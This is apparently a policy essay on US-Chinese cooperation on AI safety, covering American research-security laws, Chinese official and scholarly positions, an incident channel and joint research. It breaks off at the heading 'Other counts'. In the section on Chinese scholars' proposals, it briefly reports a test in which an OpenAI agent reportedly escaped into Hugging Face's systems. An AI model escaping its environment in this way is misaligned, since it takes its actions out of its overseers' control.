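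Both editions of the Singapore Consensus deal mainly with general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and by the same logic it would exclude software built only to recognise ships or guide a missile. Its closest recommendation to weapons is to simulate whether general-purpose vision models could help many people misuse autonomous drones. Bucknall and colleagues' verification methods might apply more to military AI, because they include ways to check whether states are complying with international agreements. An agreement on military computing could in principle use these methods. As a precedent, American and Soviet scientists once tested ways to check limits on nuclear explosions.

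Some civilian research would still help armed forces avoid accidents, because militaries use general-purpose models too. Better tests for false statements might have shown the Americans that the chatbot was unreliable before it misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. But those tests would not have changed the reporting procedure that hid the chatbot's part in the error.

Research on weapons themselves is harder to share because each side can benefit from faults in the other's weapons. A chatbot that helps a terrorist harms both countries, but China gains if an American missile can't recognise a Chinese destroyer in fog. A joint test that revealed this weakness would let Chinese captains exploit it by sailing in fog.

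### When safety research improves capability

Critics object that making a model safer often makes it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues accept this and give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. The technique makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes them more useful. American critics add that useful civilian techniques can reach the PLA.

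Sheehan replies that the decision to share a technique should depend on how much it improves safety relative to capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The figures are invented, and researchers can rarely calculate such a ratio before they share a technique. The effect of sharing also depends on who already has the technique. If both countries adopt it at once, the 2 per cent hardly changes the balance between them, but if American laboratories have used it for a year, only China gains. Sheehan partly answers this by pointing out that Chinese researchers may make the next breakthrough in testing, in which case the Americans would benefit.

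The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and control. It argues that a country gains no lasting advantage by keeping such methods secret, because a rival that lacks them may build a system nobody can control. It therefore thinks publishing some American research could be worthwhile even if China published nothing, especially if Chinese developers used the methods in models that people download worldwide. It limits this argument to alignment and control, and elsewhere supports American vigilance about intellectual property. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that unsafe AI concerns the United States wherever people build or use it.

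These replies are fairly convincing for research on keeping general-purpose models under control, and for verification, where the gain in capability is small. They are less convincing for weapons, because much of a weapon's effectiveness comes from its reliability. A missile that better distinguishes warships from fishing boats is safer for fishermen but also sinks more warships. Armed forces could more easily share safeguards that are separate from a weapon's performance, like the locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation that the United States described to the Soviet Union in the 1960s. For AI, that might mean a dependable way for a drone to return when it loses contact with its operator, although a rival could learn from even this how the drone will respond to jamming.

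## The American case for withholding cooperation, and the laws that follow it

Many members of Congress and some American analysts oppose sharing even safeguards of this kind with China. They think the United States is safer if it stays ahead of China in AI, and that cooperation mostly helps China catch up. American law reflects much of this view, but it restricts research far more than it restricts talks.

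### The argument for refusing

The argument begins with how China organises science. In the 2010s Xi made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy, under which universities and companies are supposed to help the armed forces. The professor who runs a Chinese university's image-recognition group is in no position to refuse if the PLA asks for the group's ship classifier, even though an American may have good reason to trust that professor. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, calls research partnerships with institutions linked to the Communist Party and the PLA "undeniable national security risks" in the committee's *Moolenaar Pentagon Right to Order National Security Audits of Federally Funded Research*.

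An equal exchange can also help the country that is behind more than the leader. If each shares its best method for finding software flaws, the country that is behind probably learns something new, while the leader mostly hears what it already knows. Moolenaar said in April 2026 that China is "deliberately trying to steal AI models, because it is behind us", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). He wanted to restrict distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. If China is already taking American methods without permission, a joint project would give it an easier way to get them.

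Opponents of cooperation also worry about what Beijing will ask for in return for talking. Before Trump's trip to Beijing, the China analysts Singleton and Fedasiuk warned that the United States could lose a long-term advantage once export controls became something to trade, according to FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026). Some evidence supports this worry. China complained about chip controls in Geneva in 2024. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Nothing shows that the approvals were given in exchange for AI talks, and in September American negotiators said chip controls were not under discussion. But trade officials negotiated the AI incident channel, so the people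 discussing safety also make trade deals.

The last part of the argument is that American safety depends on staying ahead of China in AI. Asked in May how Washington should approach AI talks with China, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to technology the United States refuses to sell to certain countries "because we want to be ahead" (The Star, *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make*, 2026). David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar case for export controls to a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The lead could also make the technology safer, because a country that is six months ahead can spend two of those months testing a targeting system and still field it first.

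These are good reasons not to hand over methods, but much weaker reasons not to exchange warnings. China would learn very little about American AI from a message that a drone ship has lost its navigation signal. The worry about bargaining applies to talks, but Washington can address it by keeping chips off the agenda, as MacCarthy and Schonander propose.

### Who would still talk

Semafor found that the debate after the Beijing summit didn't follow party lines. Some people saw value in an AI channel even though they didn't trust China, while others thought any dialogue could backfire. Refusing all talks makes most sense for someone who believes that American negotiators will feel they have to offer something once talks begin.

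Other sceptics accept talks on conditions. Bessent said he doubted that talks on AI would be happening if China were in the lead. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, expects meetings with China to manage tensions and test its commitments. His *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) calls for a "presumption of denial" for Chinese trade and investment proposals unless they pose no security risk or one that Washington can fully mitigate. It lists AI among the industries where Chinese investment could do harm, but doesn't discuss the AI dialogue. Applied to AI, his approach would probably allow an incident channel and rule out a joint laboratory.

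It is harder to tell whether Mast and Moolenaar would oppose an incident channel. When asked about talks, Mast explained what the United States shouldn't sell, and Moolenaar's objections concern theft, chips and research partnerships. An incident channel would involve none of these.

### What Chinese officers may see

One of the older restrictions covers contacts between the two armed forces. In the 1990s Chinese officers had broad access to American warships, exercises and even manuals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*. After evidence emerged that China had obtained American nuclear weapons technology through espionage, Congress restricted these contacts through section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000, which became law in October 1999.

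Section 1201 bars the defence secretary from authorising any exchange that would "create a national security risk" by exposing 12 areas of American military activity to the PLA. Zhou Bo, then an honorary fellow at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, named most of them in an article criticising the law (Zhou, 2015). They include nuclear operations, joint combat operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, war-fighting experiments and military space operations. The statute also covers access to Pentagon laboratories and transfers of military technology. It exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work. It also requires reports to Congress on contacts with the PLA (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

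The list doesn't mention AI, but its categories are broad enough to cover it. If the Americans demonstrated the Maven targeting software to Chinese officers, they would expose surveillance operations. A joint trial of drone ships would probably count as a war-fighting experiment. But an American officer can tell a Chinese counterpart that a drone ship is meant to stop and show a light when it loses contact with its operator, because that reveals little about how the ship fights. Inviting the counterpart into a Navy laboratory to watch engineers test the software would be much harder to justify.

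The law lets the defence secretary decide whether an exchange creates a risk, so a secretary could read it narrowly to allow closer contact or broadly to refuse almost any demonstration.

### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment, named after the former Republican congressman Frank Wolf, is stricter but applies to far fewer people. Congress has included it in annual spending acts since 2011. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. The agencies can fund such work only if another law authorises it, or if they certify to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the work won't pass on sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. NASA scientists can still attend international conferences that Chinese scientists also attend.

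Unlike the other rules, the amendment restricts bilateral talks as well as research. This led to a dispute in the amendment's first year, when the White House science office met Chinese officials anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the office had broken the law. Justice Department lawyers had advised that Congress could not use the restriction to stop the president's diplomacy.

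The amendment doesn't cover the Pentagon, the State Department or the Treasury, so it has little effect on the current AI dialogue. It would matter if the US government wanted the White House science office to run a technical exchange on testing.

### The Pentagon's list of foreign institutions

For university researchers, the most important rule is a list that Congress first required in section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. In it, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, names foreign institutions that it says raise the risk of other governments misappropriating American research. The latest version names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to the Department of War. Many belong to the PLA, but in July 2026 the department added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading civilian universities, according to The Standard's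 *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*.

The list used to be mainly a warning. Now the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish, if a university does it in collaboration with a listed institution. A guide for grant officials from the Department of War (2026) shows how this works. Take an American professor who applies for Navy money to study image recognition:

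- If the proposal includes work with Shanghai Jiao Tong, or uses its equipment, the Navy must refuse unless a senior Pentagon official grants a waiver.
- If the professor wrote a paper with someone there two years ago, the Navy must take steps to reduce the risk, but the paper alone is not a reason to refuse.
- If the professor works with a Chinese university that is on none of the government's lists, and there are no other warning signs such as Chinese funding, no extra steps are needed.

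Congress tied the ban to the section 1286 list, but Pentagon policy extends it to 12 more lists of sanctioned, blacklisted or military-linked organisations, so a professor who wants to be safe has to check all 13.

In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties with listed institutions and report by the end of the month. The universities had to end problematic partnerships to stay eligible for federal research money, according to the Department of War (2026). Newsroom America reported that all 30 had cut ties by October and that the Pentagon counted more than 80 related actions.

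The list also includes institutions involved in unofficial talks. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, but not Tsinghua University as a whole. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) dates the addition to June 2025. The list also names the National University of Defense Technology, where two of the glossary's Chinese authors teach.

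The dialogue can continue, because Brookings is not a university, private donors pay for the meetings and a glossary is not the kind of research the ban covers. But the Pentagon warns researchers that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution is a "compliance risk", so an American professor who hopes for a Pentagon grant might reasonably skip the meetings, even though no rule forbids attending.

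### Export controls and the science agreement

The Commerce Department's export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses cover knowledge as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in Boston, the law treats this as an export to China (a "deemed export"), and the company needs a licence. Universities are largely exempt when they intend to publish their results, which helps explain how American and Chinese scientists can write so many AI papers together. The exemption doesn't cover work that a company or sponsor wants to keep secret.

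The State Department licenses weapons exports, and its policy is to refuse licences for China. Its rules treat help with designing, testing or repairing a weapon as a defence service, which also needs a licence. An American who wanted to correct a fault in a Chinese missile's target recognition would be refused one, even if the aim was to stop the missile from hitting fishing boats. These restrictions probably do more than any other rule to prevent joint research on military AI in the narrow sense.

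The science and technology agreement mostly determines what the two governments will support. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the original in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it that December for five years, backdated to August. The new version leaves out AI, covers work between government agencies, and adds terms on researchers' safety, equal access to data and settling disputes. Universities and companies don't need the agreement to work together, so leaving AI out doesn't make their joint papers illegal. But an American agency can't use the agreement as the basis for an AI project with a Chinese ministry.

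### What Congress passed and what it dropped

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, restricted research less than many members of Congress had wanted. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) lists three proposals that negotiators removed.

The broadest measure that negotiators dropped was the House's SAFE Research Act, which would have stopped all federal agencies from funding researchers with ties to "hostile foreign entities". It would have covered the previous five years and counted conferences and study-abroad programmes as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). A biologist could have lost a health grant over a conference held before the law existed. Negotiators also dropped a Senate ban on contracts between Pentagon-funded universities and China, and a House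 measure that would have barred the leaders of defence research projects from working with listed organisations for three years.

The one-year extension of the Pentagon's funding ban survived as section 215, with case-by-case waivers. The act also limited American investment in Chinese AI and other technologies. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI systems from China, including DeepSeek's, but allows waivers for research and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. This could affect parallel research, because Pentagon testers would need a waiver to compare methods with a Chinese team on the same downloadable Chinese model.

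The Senate tried the contract ban again in its bill for fiscal 2027, which the website Bill Sponsor reproduces. From January 2028, the bill would bar universities that take any Pentagon research money from making contracts with China or with organisations on several government lists. It defines a contract to include any affiliation or agreement that uses the university's name, time or resources, so the ban could apply to a joint AI safety laboratory even if a charity paid for everything. It might also cover an agreement to co-host an unofficial dialogue. The bill exempts study abroad and some short-term arrangements, such as visiting professorships. A university could seek a one-year waiver, but would have to apply 120 days ahead and show that the contract helped both its students and American security.

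On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated with the House. According to the table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 216 would write the Pentagon's research security programme into permanent law and section 221 would extend the funding ban again. The Senate had put the contract ban in the same section as the programme, so the heading of section 216 doesn't show whether the ban survived. The text was still a bill when it was released.

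### Protective work that the limits also stop

Universities have objected mainly that these measures damage American science. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, and the American Physical Society both opposed the SAFE Research Act. Physics World reported that losing the funding at stake in the August audits could close whole research groups. Experts said in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) that the "steady erosion" of research ties hurts both countries.

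Another objection is that the limits can make Americans less safe. The Pentagon's funding ban depends on the partner in the research, not its subject. Suppose a Navy-funded researcher wants to work with Shanghai Jiao Tong on a test that catches chatbots inventing facts about a ship's cargo. The ban would apply, even though the test could help American analysts avoid another near-boarding like the one during the Iran war. It wouldn't apply if the same researcher worked with an unlisted Chinese university on a better way to recognise ships in satellite images, a project that would probably be more useful to the PLA.

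Supporters of the ban can answer that a project's partners are easier to check than its subject. An administrator can look up a name in a minute, but only an expert can judge whether a testing method might improve a weapon, and experts will disagree. Supporters can also point to the waivers, though a university must request one and an official must sign a statement that the project serves national security. Few universities are likely to ask after an audit that told them to end such partnerships.

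A better rule would probably combine the two tests, keeping the ban on PLA institutions but allowing work with civilian universities on a short list of safety subjects. It would cost more to run. Some useful knowledge would also still leak, so people who oppose any help to China would reject it.

### Which forms the rules allow

The entries below describe the rules as they stood in early December 2026, before the fiscal 2027 bill became law.

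| Rule | Talks, warnings, definitions and norms | Exchange of testing practice | Parallel research | Joint research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201, on contacts with the PLA | Permits, with reports to Congress | Restricts what Chinese officers may see | Restricts what the two armed forces may compare | Forbids if it creates a security risk in any of the 12 areas |
| Wolf Amendment, on NASA and the White House science office | Forbids bilateral work without certification or a specific law | Forbids on the same terms | Forbids on the same terms | Forbids on the same terms |
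| Pentagon funding ban, on listed institutions | Permits, though grant applicants may stay away | Restricts if it is part of a funded project | Restricts if the teams plan the work together | Forbids with Pentagon money, unless an official grants a waiver |
| Export controls | Permits | Permits published methods; restricts controlled ones | Permits published results; restricts controlled ones | Permits most published research; forbids help with weapons |
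| Science and technology agreement | Permits on basic science | Gives no support for AI | Gives no support for AI | Gives no support for AI, but doesn't forbid private work |
| Section 1532, on Chinese AI in the Pentagon | Permits | Permits | Restricts tests on Chinese models, with waivers | Restricts tests on Chinese models, with waivers |

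## Chinese views of what cooperation is for

American limits on chips and research affect what Chinese officials want from AI talks. In its official documents, Beijing calls for human control of weapons, equal rights to develop AI and a leading role for the United Nations. Chinese scholars make more specific proposals, and they disagree about how soon the two countries' armed forces should take part.

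### What the official documents ask for

China first set out its full position in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which it submitted to UN talks on conventional weapons. The paper asks countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control, to try to ensure that a person can suspend them at any time, and not to use immature technology that could do serious harm. China doesn't define "relevant", so each government can decide which weapons the rule covers.

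The paper also calls on major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage". This would restrict the United States more than China, because the United States would have to limit its lead while China could keep closing the gap without breaking the rule.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) deals mainly with civilian AI and has one sentence on military uses, which asks major powers to be prudent and responsible. Its main theme is that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system. China launched the initiative the day after Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and the text opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also supports UN discussions on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

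In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the country's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. Its section on military AI repeats that humans must take final responsibility and promises that China will not enter an AI arms race. It also says that China will build up its own military AI according to its defence needs and global military trends, which outsiders would struggle to distinguish from racing. Qi notes that Xi has repeatedly urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", the Chinese term for bringing AI into the armed forces.

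The white paper's AI section leaves out the 2021 line about suspending a weapon at any time. So does *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a paper by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that Beijing sent to the UN that April. The line may be missing only because these texts are shorter. In the UN submission, China asks for tests matched to the level of risk but leaves each country to write its own laws. None of these documents proposes a way for one country to check another's military AI.

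Beijing's public position in 2026 has been similar. In July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun after the September summit whether a dialogue with Washington alone meant China had moved towards the American model of governance. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly.

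China has reasons to want both UN talks and direct talks with the United States. Many developing countries share its dislike of technology restrictions, so it has allies at the UN that it would lack in direct talks. But a UN body can't tell a Chinese commander why an American drone has changed course. Direct talks could set up a way to ask the US military.

### Equal standing, incidents and chips

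Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo tied the AI talks to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, used the same phrase in November at the New York dinner where Bessent described his plans for the Shenzhen summit.

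Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's centre for AI governance, thinks reciprocity would mean the two countries exchanging incident reports, methods of evaluating models and results from mock attacks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter AI Safety in China. She said China would not accept being drawn into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She had some grounds for concern, because Bessent said around the time of the Beijing summit that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

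Who defines a serious incident matters for the same reason. If Washington alone wrote the definition, it could include the release of a powerful Chinese model that criminals might download, but exclude an American targeting program that misidentified a Chinese ship. Beijing would have to explain its companies' actions and would learn nothing about the accident that worried it most. A definition written only by Beijing could be just as one-sided.

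Chips are the most persistent grievance. The Fudan essay calls them the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. It also explains why Beijing was wary of the chips that Washington offered in May. Each approved Chinese customer could buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, but the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering. Nvidia had delivered none when the essay appeared in late May.

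In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who helps run the dialogue with Brookings, wants the two governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. She notes that Bessent had recently floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies and that China's commerce ministry had accused Washington of "AI hegemonism".

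This complaint is partly fair. An engineer whose employer may be under American sanctions next month has good reason to say little at a safety meeting. But a shortage of advanced chips doesn't prevent a Chinese duty officer from warning an American one about a stray drone.

### Why the PLA distrusts transparency

Chinese officers have traditionally held that transparency favours the stronger side. A strong force can deter a rival by showing what it has, while a weaker one depends more on keeping the rival unsure. The 2025 white paper is similarly cautious, though it doesn't make this argument and its passage on transparency concerns nuclear weapons. It says each country should disclose information voluntarily and in light of its own security, and that openness about "intentions and policies" is most useful.

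Beijing kept to that approach in the white paper. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper gave only a limited account of why China is expanding its nuclear forces. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought more detail was never likely.

Because the PLA prefers to state intentions, it finds some forms of AI cooperation much easier than others. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons revealed no secrets, but advance notice of military tests could. Suppose both navies agreed to give a week's notice of drone ship trials in the South China Sea. The same rule would apply to both, but American aircraft could use the notice to record the radio signals that Chinese drones rely on. The Americans could hold their own sensitive trials off California, where China would find it much harder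 to listen.

Warnings during an incident also reveal information. If China reported that a drone had lost its navigation signal, the Americans might learn that their jamming had worked.

Chinese officials also object that a hotline, by making American patrols close to China's coast safer, may make it easier for Washington to continue them. Beijing wants those ships and aircraft to leave. The white paper's passage on nuclear risks puts crisis prevention first and condemns the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for risk reduction.

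China's view of what cooperation is for affects whether it answers calls in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, saying the American action had not created the right atmosphere. American officials want a hotline mainly for such moments. If Beijing treats answering as a sign of good relations, calls on an AI incident channel could go unanswered when the two sides most need to talk.

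China does give notice of some military activities. The white paper cites an agreement with Russia on missile launches, and says China notified the countries concerned before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. American satellites would have detected that launch anyway, and without notice it could have looked like an attack. By the same reasoning, the PLA might agree to announce a large drone swarm that others would see and find alarming. It would probably be much less willing to report a software fault that nobody outside China had noticed.

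### What Chinese scholars propose

Xiao argues for practical cooperation without waiting for trust. She would start with AI misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments' interests are closest. Officials could name types of infrastructure that need protection and write voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber operations that use AI. A joint technical group would meet regularly to discuss testing, incident reports and how to release models responsibly.

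For emergencies, Xiao wants each country to designate contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a full crisis mechanism. She would start small partly because companies and universities have most of the expertise on advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act. She describes a recent test in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

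The negative list is probably the weakest of these proposals. Governments usually deny their cyber operations, so neither side could easily tell whether the other was keeping to it.

Xiao also criticises her own side, writing that Beijing has asked for substantive technical talks but has not published a clear agenda for them, which has let the United States shape most of the discussion.

The AI Safety in China article records her earlier call for narrow technical exchanges, including "joint or parallel scenario exercises". In a joint exercise, officials would work through a hypothetical accident together, as the Brookings-Tsinghua delegations have done. In a parallel exercise, each side would work through the same accident at home, and the two sides would then compare their choices. The parallel version would suit the PLA better, because no American would see how its officers pass information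 up to their commanders. Neither is the kind of joint research that produces code or a new test.

Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to extend the nuclear promise to Britain, France and Russia, take the principle to the UN, and perhaps apply it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would instead make the promise more detailed by dividing nuclear operations into steps and finding the risks in each. Negotiators might, for example, let AI sort satellite images but require people to confirm an attack from separate evidence.

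On other military questions, Sun is more cautious than many American advocates of talks. He expects little transparency in the near term, so he wants the governments to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". This caution is hard to reconcile with his support for examining a nuclear command system step by step, which would require each side to disclose something about how its own system works. Unofficial experts could avoid such disclosure by studying an invented system, and Sun does want them to continue work on risk assessment.

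Sun is more optimistic about incident warnings. In September he said the American proposal was technically feasible and could become the first US-China mechanism designed specifically for AI crises, according to Phoenix TV's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026). The idea had already come up in unofficial talks. He advised defining the scope and the contacts first, and warned against seeking a single grand bargain on AI.

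Qi would move faster on military matters. He wants the two countries to treat military AI as a core subject of their security dialogue, on a par with nuclear weapons. He also wants both governments to permit and encourage joint research by universities and think tanks on how AI affects military security and strategic stability. This research would lead to policy advice rather than shared weapons software.

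Chinese writers also disagree about who should lead. AI Safety in China reports that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Beijing think tank, argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules. That is hard to reconcile with Beijing's demand for UN leadership. Sun denies that he wants a "G2", a world run by two powers, and Cai wants developing countries to be included.

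### The agenda for November

Four weeks after Xiao complained that Beijing had no public agenda, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, suggested one in an article. The full version, CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), quotes a person connected with the Chinese negotiating team, who said that the two sides had so little time at the September talks that they mainly stated their attitudes and concerns, and that they planned to take up specific issues in November.

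Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a shorter version, condenses the proposals:

1. Agree on how to classify AI risks and rank their severity, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
2. Settle which incidents the governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report.
3. Place AI within wider US-China exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for other countries.

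The account put definitions first on the grounds that the two sides were misunderstanding each other. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". A Chinese standards committee sorts AI risks into risks within the technology, risks from its use and indirect risks, while researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use seven categories. According to the article, Americans worry more about AI destroying or controlling humanity, while the Chinese worry more about harm from everyday use.

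The second proposal is surprisingly strict, since neither government has publicly suggested consequences for failing to report an incident. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the PLA's unease about disclosure, although the article discusses AI models that escape or go out of control and doesn't mention weapons. Because the most capable models are American, a strict duty to report such incidents might at first give Beijing more information than it gave Washington.

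The agenda shows what a well-connected state outlet thought reasonable, but the Chinese government has not adopted it publicly.

### Two orders of priority

The American column below relies mainly on Bessent's public remarks, including the November speech covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. The Chinese column combines official statements with proposals from scholars and state media.

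| Subject | American priority | Chinese priority |
|---|---|---|
| First task | Set up alerts and exchange testing methods | Agree on what counts as a major risk, then write the rules for alerts |
| Terrorists and criminals | The main aim Bessent gave in May | Xi wants joint prevention; Xiao would start here |
| Incident channel | Proposed it, for national security events | Accepted it; Yuyuan Tantian wants deadlines and consequences |
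| Testing before release | High; Bessent expects to exchange best practices | Scholars support exchanges on equal terms; absent from Yuyuan Tantian's list |
| Human control | Human judgment in command; Bessent reports a promise on military decisions | A constant theme, usually stated as a general principle |
| Military talks | Few details from Bessent | Sun would go slowly; Qi wants a regular channel |
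| Chip controls | Off the agenda | A recurring grievance, and Fudan's test of sincerity |
| Other countries | Spread American practices and values | Make rules through the UN, with more say for developing countries |

The two sides could probably work together on most of the first five subjects, although they would take them in a different order. If they open a channel before agreeing on definitions, the first call may confuse whoever answers it. But settling the definitions first could mean spending years classifying risks without a channel. A short provisional list of incidents that both already consider serious would let officials start using the channel while experts worked on the remaining definitions.

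### Does Beijing want safety, status or chips?

Beijing's record is evidence against the suspicion, held by some Americans, that it agrees to AI talks mainly to get chips. Greer kept chip controls out of the September negotiations, yet within a week Beijing had agreed to both the AI dialogue and the incident channel. It had also made the nuclear promise in 2024 without any relief from the controls.

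Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the meeting. Mao criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" but made no threat, according to China News Service. The meeting went ahead, and Xi again called for coordination on AI safety.

This is fairly good evidence that Beijing doesn't treat chips as a precondition, though it may still hope to get them. China's commerce ministry described the September exchange as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), so chips could easily come up again. Accepting the channel also required little of Beijing, because the public terms don't oblige it to report anything.

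The suspicion about status is harder to test. Stanciuc reported that Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and a dialogue between the two alone confirms China's rank whether or not it achieves anything. A government interested only in status would make announcements and avoid obligations. The September agreements fit that pattern, but Washington has published no more detail than Beijing has. Beijing could ease the suspicion by naming an agency to staff the line, accepting a deadline for replies and reporting an embarrassing accident of its own.

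So far, Beijing has broken off security talks more over Taiwan than over chips. It cut military contacts in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. An incident channel would be most useful during a crisis over Taiwan, when Beijing would also be most likely to stop answering.

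## Does joint research give a rival military advantage?

Joint research is more divisive than an incident channel. Opponents say it helps the PLA build better weapons, while supporters say the PLA could learn most of the same things from journals. The evidence comes mainly from counts of papers that Americans co-wrote with researchers at Chinese institutions linked to the military, and from an exchange between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s.

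### Papers the Pentagon paid for

The most detailed count is in *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report that Republicans on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released in September 2025. Investigators searched a database for papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon money or support and had a Chinese partner. They found about 1,400, linked to more than 300 grants. They then looked up the Chinese institutions and authors, mostly in Chinese-language sources. More than 700 papers, just over half, had partners in what the committee calls China's "defense research and industrial base".

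The press release from the House Select Committee on China, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), raises the second figure to "approximately 800" and puts the funding at more than $2.5 billion. That would be almost $1.8 million per paper, so the sum probably includes the full value of grants that also paid for much other work.

The committee defines the defence base broadly, to include PLA bodies, arms companies, the intelligence services and laboratories that China designates for defence work. It also includes the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA, and every university that China's defence industry regulator helps to run. This last category includes Shanghai Jiao Tong and Sun Yat-sen, large universities that teach and study far more than weapons. The committee therefore counts a paper co-written with a physicist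 at Sun Yat-sen the same as one co-written with a nuclear weapons laboratory.

The committee says the joint papers covered fields including advanced materials, high-strength alloys, optical devices and ballistic impact. A few of its case studies concern AI and autonomous systems. In 2025, researchers from two American universities published a paper with researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang, one of the Seven Sons, on the mathematics of making a series of decisions under uncertainty. The Navy partly funded it through a grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems". Two 2023 papers with Beihang authors covered how robot swarms organise themselves and how to search for moving targets.

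These subjects have obvious military uses, though the same mathematics can help a warehouse robot plan its route. The title of the Navy's grant indicates what the Navy wanted from the research, but it is weaker evidence of what Beihang learned.

The committee has stronger evidence from another field. It obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body, about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership helped China develop materials and technologies for advanced weapons. The document may exaggerate to make the project look good, but unlike a list of co-authors, it is a Chinese source that describes a military benefit.

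### Other counts

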